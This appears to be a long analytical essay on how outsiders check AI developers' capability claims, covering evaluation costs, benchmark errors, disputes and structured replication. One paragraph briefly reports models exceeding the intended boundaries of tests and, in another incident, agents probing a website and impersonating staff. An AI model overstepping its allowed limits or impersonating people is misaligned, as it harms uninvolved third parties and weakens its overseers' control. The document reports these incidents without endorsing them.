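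An outsider soon confirmed that the new version ran. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) followed the instructions Cursor had by then added and got a working window. Google's home page and Willison's own blog were legible and mostly correct, with obvious glitches such as a huge plus sign near the search button. Willison took the glitches as a sign that the agents had not just wrapped an existing engine.

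In an interview published as *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin explained that JavaScript was switched off because the agents had not finished the engine. The agents had chosen nearly all the borrowed components, since Lin's instructions did not say what they had to write themselves. They could also leave small errors in the code for a while, because requiring every version to compile would have slowed them down.

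This makes the 100 failed versions less damning than they first seem. At their peak the agents saved thousands of versions an hour, so 100 could cover only a few minutes, and an earlier version may well have worked, as Lin maintained. But Cursor had given outsiders no way to find it. The repair also left open a question from one reader, who asked what Lin had done after people failed to compile the code. The answer matters because the agents were said to have worked without human help, and running the browser does not reveal it.

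Cursor's agents did produce a browser that could show real pages, though it was slow and had no working JavaScript. The claim that they built it "from scratch" was an exaggeration. Later that month the critic, embedding-shapes, built a basic browser in three days with a single agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, called it "really impressive". It took 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million for Cursor's, and used no outside Rust packages. This shows that displaying a simple web page is weak evidence that a project needed thousands of agents. It does not refute Cursor's claim about autonomy, because a person steered the single agent throughout, whereas Cursor's agents ran on their own.

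## What makes a claim cheap or costly to check

Anyone could check whether Cursor's browser compiled, but no outsider, however much they spent, could have checked whether Cursor's agents had worked without human help.

To check a claim, an outsider needs access to the model or the evidence, computing power to run the test, and time to set it up and read the results. Some results also need an expert to judge them, and some tests put the checker at risk of losing an account or facing a lawsuit. Whether a check happens at all usually depends on access. Users may have to wait for permission to download even published weights. Once outsiders have access, a short question-and-answer test usually requires mostly time, a test of agents or a retraining study mostly computing power, and a mathematical proof written in ordinary prose mostly expert judgement.

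### What a test costs to run

Multiple-choice tests are the cheapest to rerun. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 graduate-level science questions. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in January 2025, a model that could score 75% on the test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

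Agents cost far more because each task takes many steps. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a page of Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), lists prices for running a random 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $463.90. DeepSWE, a newer coding test by Datacurve, has 113 tasks, and each model attempts each one four times, according to Epoch AI. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported a median price of $5.80 per attempt for GPT-5.5. The total cost depends on the average, which a few long attempts can raise above the median. Datacurve's June update, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), gives averages of $7.23 for GPT-5.5 and $21.63 for Claude Fable 5.

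| Test and model | Questions or attempts | Price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, January 2025 model | 198 | $0.30 | $59 |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.6 Luna | 198 | $0.0004 | $0.08 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | $9.28 | $464 |
| DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 (median price) | 452 | $5.80 | $2,600 |
| DeepSWE v1.1, GPT-5.5 (average price) | 452 | $7.23 | $3,270 |
| DeepSWE v1.1, Claude Fable 5 (average price) | 452 | $21.63 | $9,780 |

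HAL leaves out the discount that providers give for text they have already processed, so its actual bill was probably lower.

Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of reaching a given score falls 13-fold a year, but the lower price is for a newer model. Anyone checking a company's claim about an older model still has to pay that model's price. Launch claims also tend to be about new high scores, which are expensive at first. The price of a newly reached score falls by about 66% in a quarter, so a checker who waited three months could test the same level of skill for about a third of the money, but on a different model. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimated that a thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year, although the same capabilities would soon be cheap to use.

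A precise score costs much more than a rough one. Rearranging the formula for the standard error gives the number of tasks a checker needs:

n = p(1 − p)/SE²

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 72% of HAL's 50 tasks, which gives a standard error of 6.3 points. Reducing that error to 2 points would take 504 tasks, roughly the whole of SWE-bench Verified, and cost about $4,700 at the same price per task. Reducing it to 1 point would take 2,016 tasks, about four times as many as SWE-bench Verified has. HAL's 50-task scores are rough enough that two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 with the same scaffold scored 54% and 68%.

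A cheaper rerun can also wrongly suggest that a claim is false. HAL lists a second entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a different scaffold, that cost $96 instead of $464 but scored only 40%. Spending more doesn't guarantee a higher score either. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compares two agents on a web browsing test, one that scored 40% for $1,577 and another that scored 42% for $171.

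HAL's first full round covered nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts. Hugging Face calculates that running everything eight times, to see how much the scores vary, would cost about $320,000. HAL has since paused its testing of new models so it can work on reliability. One run of PaperBench, a test in which agents replicate research papers, costs about $9,500, close to SAI's median estimate of $8,900 for rerunning the experiments of a real conference paper.

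Testers can cut some of these costs by using fewer questions. Hugging Face reports that researchers have reduced the computing needed for question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 with little change in the models' ranking. For agent tests, the best reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5, and no general method exists for tests that involve training a model. A reduced test is most useful for catching large exaggerations, because it may preserve the ranking without reproducing each score to within a point or two.

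Sharing results would save money too, since a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same test. Datacurve published every DeepSWE transcript, so phly95 could analyse 13,424 attempts in *DeepSWE Benchmark Report*. Those attempts had cost $64,697 to run, and somebody else had paid for nearly all of them. Shared transcripts allow reanalysis, but replication still requires new runs.

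### Time and expert judgement

For a $59 test, the checker's time often costs more than the computing. At $50 an hour, four hours spent matching the prompt and fixing the answer extraction cost $200, and most informal checkers are unpaid. Clear instructions can reduce that time almost to zero. In August 2025, SWE-bench (2025) published a command that anyone could use to reproduce its GPT-5-mini results for $18.

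Expert judgement is harder to get, and the need for it has little to do with how hard the result was to find. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and one on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to verify. The attack runs in a few hours on a weakened version of the scheme, so Anthropic could share the code and let anyone check whether it recovered secret keys and forged signatures.

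The AES result was a speedup, which is harder to demonstrate by running code. A Lean proof can help, but Green notes that experts often still have to check the wording of the theorem. Without a Lean proof, people have to read the whole argument, as First Proof's paid graders did.

### What money cannot buy

Some claims cannot be checked at any price, most often because a description of the test is missing. In the first week of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models. In the published scores, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 beat OpenAI's GPT-6 at agentic coding and was far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, doubted that comparison because the companies had said so little about their harnesses, prompts and sampling. Without those details, an outsider could pay for a thousand runs and still not know whether any of them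 used the company's settings.

A model can also become unavailable while someone is testing it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, quotes the company as saying it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Datacurve was partway through its DeepSWE tests and lost 73 of 2,260 attempts, so it calculated Fable 5's score from the rest. The missing attempts can have changed the overall result only slightly.

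Anthropic had restored Fable 5 by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Falcon Internet's *Claude Fable 5 Is Back* (2026) says the restored version differed slightly from the old one. This is weak evidence, but if the claim is right, nobody outside Anthropic can now repeat a test from early June. Companies also routinely retire models, a problem SAI encountered during its audit.

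Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a coding test with private questions, built on code that the company licensed from other businesses. Models cannot find the solutions online, so the leaks that affected SWE-bench should not occur. But outsiders cannot rerun the test or look for tests that reject correct work. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and each of eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task eight times. The top score of 38.8% corresponds to 31 successes in 80 attempts, and a single faulty task could move a score by up to ten points.

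Claims about unreleased models are harder still to check. In an extreme case, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, reporting that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

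The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, so officials could examine them. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

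The notices are good evidence that the weaknesses exist, because the agencies had access to the findings and urged a costly change in response. The companies are also replacing their own encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. The public still cannot tell how serious the weaknesses are. It also cannot judge the capability claim, because the statement does not explain how much of the discovery was the models' work. Withholding the details is reasonable if they would help attackers. Anthropic could be more open about HAWK and AES in July because neither attack affected a system in use.

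### Who checks, and what they choose

Few people are paid to check someone else's announcement, so the work falls to those with another reason. Many are curious, which may be why embedding-shapes built a browser after testing Cursor's. Others need the answer for their own work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the institute's own staff. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

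Finding a serious error can also build a reputation, as it did for the three MIT students who exposed the flaws in the claim about GPT-4 and their university's exams. Publishers can also sell the results. For example, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reviewed new models for a paid newsletter, using a 206-task benchmark that their firm, SemiAnalysis, had released the same month.

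Some of the most thorough checks come from rivals, who have reason both to look hard for faults and to exaggerate them. Datacurve published its audit of SWE-bench Pro while launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, which it reported made almost no grading errors. Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, also has a conflict of interest because, as VentureBeat notes, it sells evaluation services to the developers whose models it ranks. Readers can best protect themselves by favouring rivals who publish their evidence, as Datacurve did, though VentureBeat still thought that DeepSWE's results needed independent reproduction.

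Grants tend to reward new tests more than repeated ones. Sala's *The Art & Science of Benchmarking Agents* describes a $3 million programme, run with Hugging Face and several AI companies, that funds new benchmarks. Someone who reruns an existing benchmark and confirms the developer's score has little to show a funder or post on X.

These motives steer checkers towards claims that are surprising, popular and easy to test. Cursor's browser and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model both had a large audience on X and code that outsiders could run. Checking a modest score on an obscure benchmark would bring no audience. Most published scores are more like this, which helps explain why Reuel and colleagues so rarely found scores from both the developer and an outsider. A claim that has gone unchallenged for months may be sound, or it may never have interested anyone enough to test it.

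### Account bans, filters and legal risk

Rerunning a maths test carries little personal risk for a researcher. The risk is greater when the claim is about hacking or other harmful skills, because a proper test looks like misuse. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* describes automated monitors for suspicious activity and acknowledges that they may affect people doing legitimate security work. A company can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms of service, and a researcher may also worry about being sued for breach of contract or under anti-hacking laws.

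Filters can also ruin the measurement. OpenAI's commercially available models block most cybersecurity prompts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). If a harness counts each refusal as a failure, an outsider with an ordinary account will get a low score that reflects the filter more than the model's skill.

To address this, OpenAI vets researchers and lifts many of the filters for those it accepts. This makes better tests possible, but the company chooses who may run them, can withdraw permission, and still requires approved users to follow its usage policies. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* mentions researchers who reported losing access to the trusted programme. A checker who depends on such access has a reason to avoid annoying the company, even if it never threatens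 them.

In the 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues asked AI developers to protect researchers who test models in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing faults. Developers would promise not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts. The paper argued that company access programmes are no substitute, because the company still selects the researchers. These protections would remove much of the personal risk, but they would not give researchers access to an unreleased model or a missing prompt.

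Developers have reasons for limiting outside testing besides avoiding embarrassment. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Some of these evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its full ability. Tests can also harm people who have no part in them. In October 2026, during a third-party evaluation involving Trajectory Labs, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data. A blanket right to test would make such accidents more likely. A narrower safe harbour that protected only researchers who kept the model properly contained would answer much of this objection, although small teams might struggle to afford the containment.

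### How AI changes the cost

AI has made claims much less work to check. An OpenAI model found a bug in one of Sakana's kernels for an X user, and Cursor's automated auditor read hundreds of transcripts, which would have taken a person weeks. Agents can also install old software and try a paper's code, tedious work that used to discourage volunteers. But an agent's report is a claim that someone may have to check, especially when teams using agents disagree, as they did at Hugging Face's reproduction event.

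The same tools let companies and researchers make claims faster. The ten results that OpenAI announced together in August 2026 ranged across maths and computer science, so no single specialist could assess them all. Green finds the results of such work frustrating and considers human attention "more necessary than ever". The exceptions are results that come with their own test, such as the HAWK attack or a Lean proof of a well-understood statement.

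In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader called Mira pointed out that the falling price they measured covers only getting an answer. Using the answer also involves retries, software to verify it and a person to sign it off, and Mira expects the price of these to fall much more slowly. Nobody has measured that price in the same way, though the claims in mathematics are consistent with Mira's view. Lean can check a long proof in a day, but it took a specialist to notice OpenAI's missing citation.

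Models could also do part of that job. Before announcing that a problem was previously unsolved, a company could have a model search the literature, as GPT-5 did for the Erdős problems.

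## How often claims are corrected, and how often the checkers are wrong

Nobody appears to have measured what share of companies' capability claims need correcting. Doing so would require a list of every claim, including those that outsiders confirmed and those that nobody tested. The closest thing, Reuel and colleagues' database, records scores rather than claims and does not track later corrections.

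Famous disputes can't show how often claims are wrong, because checkers favour claims that are surprising or popular. Suppose companies make 1,000 claims in a year and 100 of them are wrong. Checkers test the 50 that look most suspicious, find 25 wrong, and get 15 corrected. Half of the tested claims failed, although only 10% of all claims are wrong and companies corrected 1.5%. Someone who follows the news will hear about most of the 25 failures and few of the 25 confirmations, and may conclude that nearly every claim is false.

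Estimates are better when researchers choose the claims by a rule, without knowing how the checks will turn out. A few small studies come close to this.

### Eight scores on GPQA Diamond

The most direct comparison covers eight models released between 2023 and 2025, one from each of eight developers. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each developer on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and compared its own score with the published one.

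| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
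| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by the standard error. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction is conventionally considered statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. The largest result was 1.0. Epoch concluded that most developers' scores closely match its own and that systematic overstatement seems to be rare.

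The test could have caught only fairly large exaggerations. A published score had to be about 4 points off for Grok 4, and more than 6 points off for Opus 4.1 or R1, before the difference counted as significant. A developer that added two or three points to every score would have passed. The reruns also used the same questions as the developers' own tests, so the standard errors overstate the role of chance and some of the small differences may be real.

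There is weak evidence that developers tend to report higher scores than Epoch finds. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. The seven exclude Mistral, which had published no GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time. Developers may simply know the best settings for their own models.

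Eight comparisons also say little about how common large discrepancies are. If a share r of all claims would fail the test, the chance that none of n randomly chosen claims fails is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding no failures:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures in eight claims, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 31%. For the seven true first-party scores, it is 35%. Bringing the limit below 5% would take 59 comparisons without a failure. The calculation also assumes a random sample, but Epoch took one leading model from each developer.

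Agreement between developers and outsiders also depends on the test. GPQA is multiple-choice, and changes to the scoring rule move its results by a point or less, so one would expect the two to agree on it. Agreement on GPQA doesn't carry over to other claims about the same models or by the same companies. Meta's GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick was within three points of Epoch's, but the model's LMArena ranking came from a different version. OpenAI's GPQA score for GPT-5 was within about a point of Epoch's, but its preview version of o3 had scored 15 points higher on FrontierMath than the released version of o3.

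### Three partial counts

Other studies count something related to corrections, and each uses a different denominator.

| What the study counted | Count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that include any third-party evaluation | 8 | 40 technical reports on open-weight models |
| Models with both a first-party and a third-party score | 12 | 401 models with a score on MMLU-Pro |
| Discussions about failing to reproduce a score | about 6 | 12 discussions of benchmarks on Hugging Face |

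The first count covers launch documents. Türkoğlu drew the 40 reports at random, stratified by year, from 64 eligible papers linked in the documentation of a popular Hugging Face software library. Of the library's 171 model designs, 80 had no linked paper and so could not be sampled. These are the least documented models, so third-party evaluation may be rarer among open-weight models in general than 8 in 40 suggests. But outsiders often test a model after its report comes out, and the count misses those tests. It also doesn't show whether the eight outside evaluations agreed with the developers.

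The share in the second row, 12 out of 401 models (3%), is low mainly because the database holds so few developers' scores for this test. Reuel and colleagues list 383 models with only third-party scores, six with only first-party scores and 12 with both. Developers' scores therefore exist for just 18 models, and outsiders have tested 12 of those. The 3% is not evidence that outsiders rarely check developers' claims. The same caution applies to the database's headline figure that 98.2% of combinations of model and benchmark have a score from only one party. In many of these cases that party is an outsider, so there is no company claim to check.

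The rate of disagreement depends just as heavily on which cases are counted. Among all combinations that more than one party reported, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Among only the 181 cases in which several organisations had a score on the same measure, the figure was 51.9%. On MMLU-Pro, 166 models had scores from at least two organisations, and the scores for only six differed by more than the threshold.

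Some of those disagreements may not be real. In one of the MMLU-Pro cases, Hugging Face gives Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9%, while the testing group Arcadia Impact gives it 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. Software matched the model and benchmark names in the database, and hand checks of samples of 200 found that it had identified 98.3% of the models correctly but only 77.4% of the benchmarks.

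The third count comes from 662 Hugging Face threads that Liu and colleagues sorted by topic. Only 12 were about benchmarks, and about half of those involved trouble reproducing a reported score. Users who get the announced score have no reason to start a discussion, so this doesn't mean that half of all attempts fail. The 662 threads were sampled from 3,630, which suggests a total of about 70 benchmark discussions for 38 popular models, or roughly two per model.

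### Corrections that raise the score

Outsiders who examine the test itself, rather than the company's report, often find that the published scores are too low. If the answer key contains a mistake, a model that answers that question correctly is marked wrong, both in the company's run and in every rerun.

Many problems in the FrontierMath benchmark had errors, even though expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem before it was added. Epoch AI had a random subsample reviewed a second time, and those reviews found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42%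 of the problems and left 338 problems in the set.

The final figure is about eight times the first estimate. Some of the increase may come from a stricter definition of error, but human reviewers can also easily miss mistakes in problems that can take a specialist hours or days. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified also rose, from Epoch AI's 5–10% of tasks flawed to 16.4% or more in OpenAI's later partial audit.

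Physics tests produced even larger corrections. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics*, had physicists, mostly at Yale, review apparent failures by leading models on six benchmarks where those models had scored poorly. The physicists attributed 194 of the 308 cases to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the grading software and 19 to the model.

On PHYBench, the grader was wrong in 40 of 56 apparent failures. A typical error involved the tension in a rope tied around three balls. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the answer key had √6P/18. The two are equal, but the benchmark's software compared how they were written and gave the model zero.

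The best-known of the six tests is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on the full 202 questions and 78.7% on the 116 that remained after review. The physicists reviewed the 98 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier set of runs, and removed 86 that they judged defective.

Removing the questions accounts for the whole rise. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95.5 correct answers. If the model had earned nothing on the 86 removed questions, those 95.5 answers would be 82% of the remaining 116, slightly more than the 78.7% it got. The correction therefore depends on whether the 86 questions were rightly judged defective.

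The method was also much more likely to raise the model's score than to lower it. The physicists did not audit questions the model had passed, so they could not find cases where it had matched a wrong answer or guessed what a vague question meant. Choosing questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed may also have favoured it over other models. Its lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points before the audit to 3 points afterwards.

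*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a separate review of the same exam, found fewer faults. It examined 99 physics questions, chosen because they had exact answers and needed several steps of reasoning. The reference answer was wrong or physically impossible for 16 of them. The authors later dropped 11 more questions, some because they were ill-posed or inconsistent. At most 27 questions (27%) were therefore faulty, compared with 43% in the Yale audit. The two groups examined different selections and may have applied different standards, but even the lower figure means the original scores were too low.

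The evidence is stronger for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory. The experts examined all 50 questions, regardless of how the model had answered them. They repaired 29, mostly by correcting the answer or adding a missing assumption, and removed one. With the same grading method, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Removing one question could have raised the score by little more than a point, so the repairs account for nearly all of the 26-point rise. Experts can make a question easier while clarifying it, although Ansari and colleagues say they avoided this.

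It is harder to tell who is right on a third test, CritPt. Artificial Analysis had measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3% on the test's 70 challenges. The official answers are not public, so the auditors worked out their own for 56 of the challenges. Before they changed any question's wording, the model scored 82.6% on those 56. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% overall, about twice the earlier result. Either many of the official answers or grades are wrong, many of the auditors' answers are wrong, or the two groups gave the model different tools and settings. Ansari and colleagues suspect the official evaluation is at fault, and note that Anthropic has independently reported expert corrections to the same test.

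Ansari and colleagues also gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them.

### When the checker is wrong

One missing piece of software can cause a checker to raise a false alarm. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) describes testing Datacurve's coding benchmark shortly after its release by checking whether the reference solution for each of the 113 tasks passed that task's tests. The check used no AI model, took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar.

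In the first run, all 113 solutions failed. Kim reasoned that 113 identical failures probably had one cause, and so did not announce that the benchmark was completely broken. The rented machine lacked a plugin that the test software needed, so every task had stopped before the tests began. With the plugin installed, 109 solutions passed and four failed. Kim reran those four one at a time, and they failed again.

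Kim said the four failures might have come from a broken task, a test that gives different results from run to run, or outside software that had changed since Datacurve built the test environment. Datacurve's update two weeks later, *DeepSWE v1.1*, fixed problems caused by changed software and removed unreliable tests on some tasks. It also changed how the benchmark ran and scored the agents. Of the ten combinations of model and effort setting tested under both versions, six scored higher on v1.1 and four scored lower, with changes from −3.8 to +9.1 points. The average size of the change was 3.3 points, and the order of the top models stayed the same. Some of the change was due to chance, because the agents attempted the tasks again.

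Kim's first result never became a public accusation, but a 2025 dispute shows how errors can accumulate when everyone publishes. That June, Apple researchers released *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used puzzles of adjustable difficulty to test the claim that "reasoning" models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet can work through hard problems. As the puzzles got bigger, the models' accuracy fell to zero, and many readers took this as proof that the models could not really reason.

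One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. In another, pairs of people had to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who could be left with whom.

Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, soon posted a rebuttal written with Anthropic's Claude Opus. He pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Apple had included such cases, so the models had failed at puzzles that cannot be solved. He also argued that the models had run out of room to write down the longer Hanoi solutions, and reported that they could instead write a short program to print the moves.

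The objection about the river puzzle was correct and serious, but the one about the Tower of Hanoi was only partly right. At five tokens per move, fifteen disks would take about 164,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 Apple allowed. Ten disks would take only about 5,000, yet the models were already failing at around that size. The rebuttal had overestimated how quickly the answer's length grows. Lawsen later explained that it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but by then people had shared it widely as a refutation.

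A third group, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They let the models solve the Hanoi puzzle in stages, so that the length of the answer mattered less, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. When the group used only river puzzles that had a solution, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. New runs were needed to show that Apple's result held up in part for the Hanoi puzzle but not for the river puzzle.

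Such stories cannot show how often checkers are wrong, just as exposures cannot show how often companies are. At Hugging Face's reproduction event, independent teams disagreed about 11% of the papers. The true rate of conflict is higher, because only papers examined by at least two teams could show a conflict. A conflict also does not show which team was wrong, and two teams can make the same mistake. In the physics audit, automatic graders were at fault in 31% of the apparent failures, but that figure comes from tests the auditors already suspected of being unfair.

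### Rates by type of claim

The evidence suggests that leading developers rarely exaggerate their released models' scores on question-and-answer tests by a large amount, but it consists of seven developer-reported scores on one benchmark. Faults in the tests, such as errors in the answer key, seem to affect these scores more often than false reporting does, and usually lower them.

No similar sample exists for tests of agents, where the scaffold and the scoring rule can change a score by ten points or more. Claims about agents also get less independent attention. Reuel and colleagues found that only the developer had reported a score in 15.1% of cases on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The direction of error is also less predictable, because a score can be too high if the agent finds the answer online or too low if a test rejects good work.

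Claims that a new method caused an improvement are probably the least reliable. Türkoğlu's 40 reports contained 73 claims that a new part of a model's design or training was an advance. Only 19 came with a proper ablation. Another 20 came with a comparison that changed other things too, and 34 had no comparison. An untested claim may still be true, but similar claims have a poor record. Türkoğlu cites Narang and colleagues, who tested many proposed improvements to the transformer in one shared set-up and found that most did not help. SAI's audit of conference papers is less informative on this point because many of its failures came from missing files or unfinished runs.

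For mathematical proofs, a few individual announcements allow a complete count of corrections. OpenAI withdrew one of the six First Proof answers it had thought probably correct, whereas the complaints about its ten Lean-checked results of August 2026 concerned credit, not validity. These numbers are tiny, but they fit what one would expect if computer checking reduces errors.

Demonstrations have no usable denominator at all, since even a complete list of published videos would leave out the attempts that companies discarded.

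## How structured replication works

In a structured replication, the checkers choose the claims, method, number of runs and publication rule in advance, so they can estimate what share of claims hold up. Several AI testing programmes already have parts of this design. The best example of the other parts comes from social science, where researchers have replicated large numbers of published findings.

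### Drawing claims by lot

The checkers first need a list of claims, such as every score in the major developers' launch announcements for one year. They then pick from it at random, preferably sampling question-and-answer scores, agent scores and claims about methods separately, since these probably fail to replicate at different rates.

SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA, applied structured replication to social science. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's replication study, which drew papers at random from well-known journals in six fields, including psychology and economics. The team completed replications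 of 274 claims from 164 papers. By the most common standard, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49.3% of the papers replicated. Because the papers were drawn at random, this figure is an estimate for the journals as a whole.

However, the sample did not stay fully random. Teams started work on 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164, because each replication needed willing researchers with the right skills and enough money. Psychology made up 24% of the papers drawn but 35% of those completed, while education's share fell from 11% to 8%. In AI, teams would probably run the cheap question-and-answer tests and skip the expensive agent tests. Checkers can limit the damage by publishing every claim drawn, with a reason for each one they did not test, and by reporting a separate replication rate for each type of claim.

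The median effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Tyner and colleagues expected some decline because they had selected only positive results, some of which were inflated by luck. Launch announcements are similarly selective. If a company runs 30 benchmarks and advertises its ten best results, some of those scores will be lucky, and an honest rerun will on average produce slightly lower ones.

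Even with a perfect draw, a small sample gives a rough answer. Suppose 6 of 60 randomly drawn claims fail. The estimated failure rate p is 10%, and a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With 60 claims tested, the 95% confidence range (z = 1.96) for the failure rate is about 5% to 20%. If 24 of 240 claims failed, the range would be about 7% to 14%. Testing four times as many claims would therefore roughly halve the uncertainty.

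### Agreeing the method in advance

Each SCORE team wrote down its study design and planned analysis before starting. An independent editor sent the plan to reviewers, including an original author if one was willing, and the team publicly registered the approved version. In an AI replication, the developer would likewise comment on the prompts, scaffold and computing budget before anyone knew the result. That would make it harder for the developer to blame a low score on poor elicitation, and the replication team could not keep adjusting the set-up until it got the score it expected.

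Without such an agreement, a difference between results can stay unexplained even after careful testing. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings but cannot identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

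The protocol has to specify in advance how the test is set up and how the testers access the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* distinguishes these two parts of benchmarking. The protocol also needs a rule for failed connections and a deadline for the developer's comments, or the developer could delay the test indefinitely.

A developer may ask for a set-up that ordinary customers cannot get, as happened with o3. The checkers can run the test twice, once with the developer's set-up and once with a common one. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* allows for this on ARC-AGI-3. The common set-up is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry its own notes forward. The developer's set-up uses the company's own features for managing long conversations. The foundation reports the two scores separately.

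### Held-out questions and who controls them

A held-out set protects the test from contamination only if the developer cannot access it. ARC Prize sends its hidden tasks to companies' APIs, so it requires the companies to agree not to keep any data. It still calls these tasks "semi-private" because some could leak over time, and it plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

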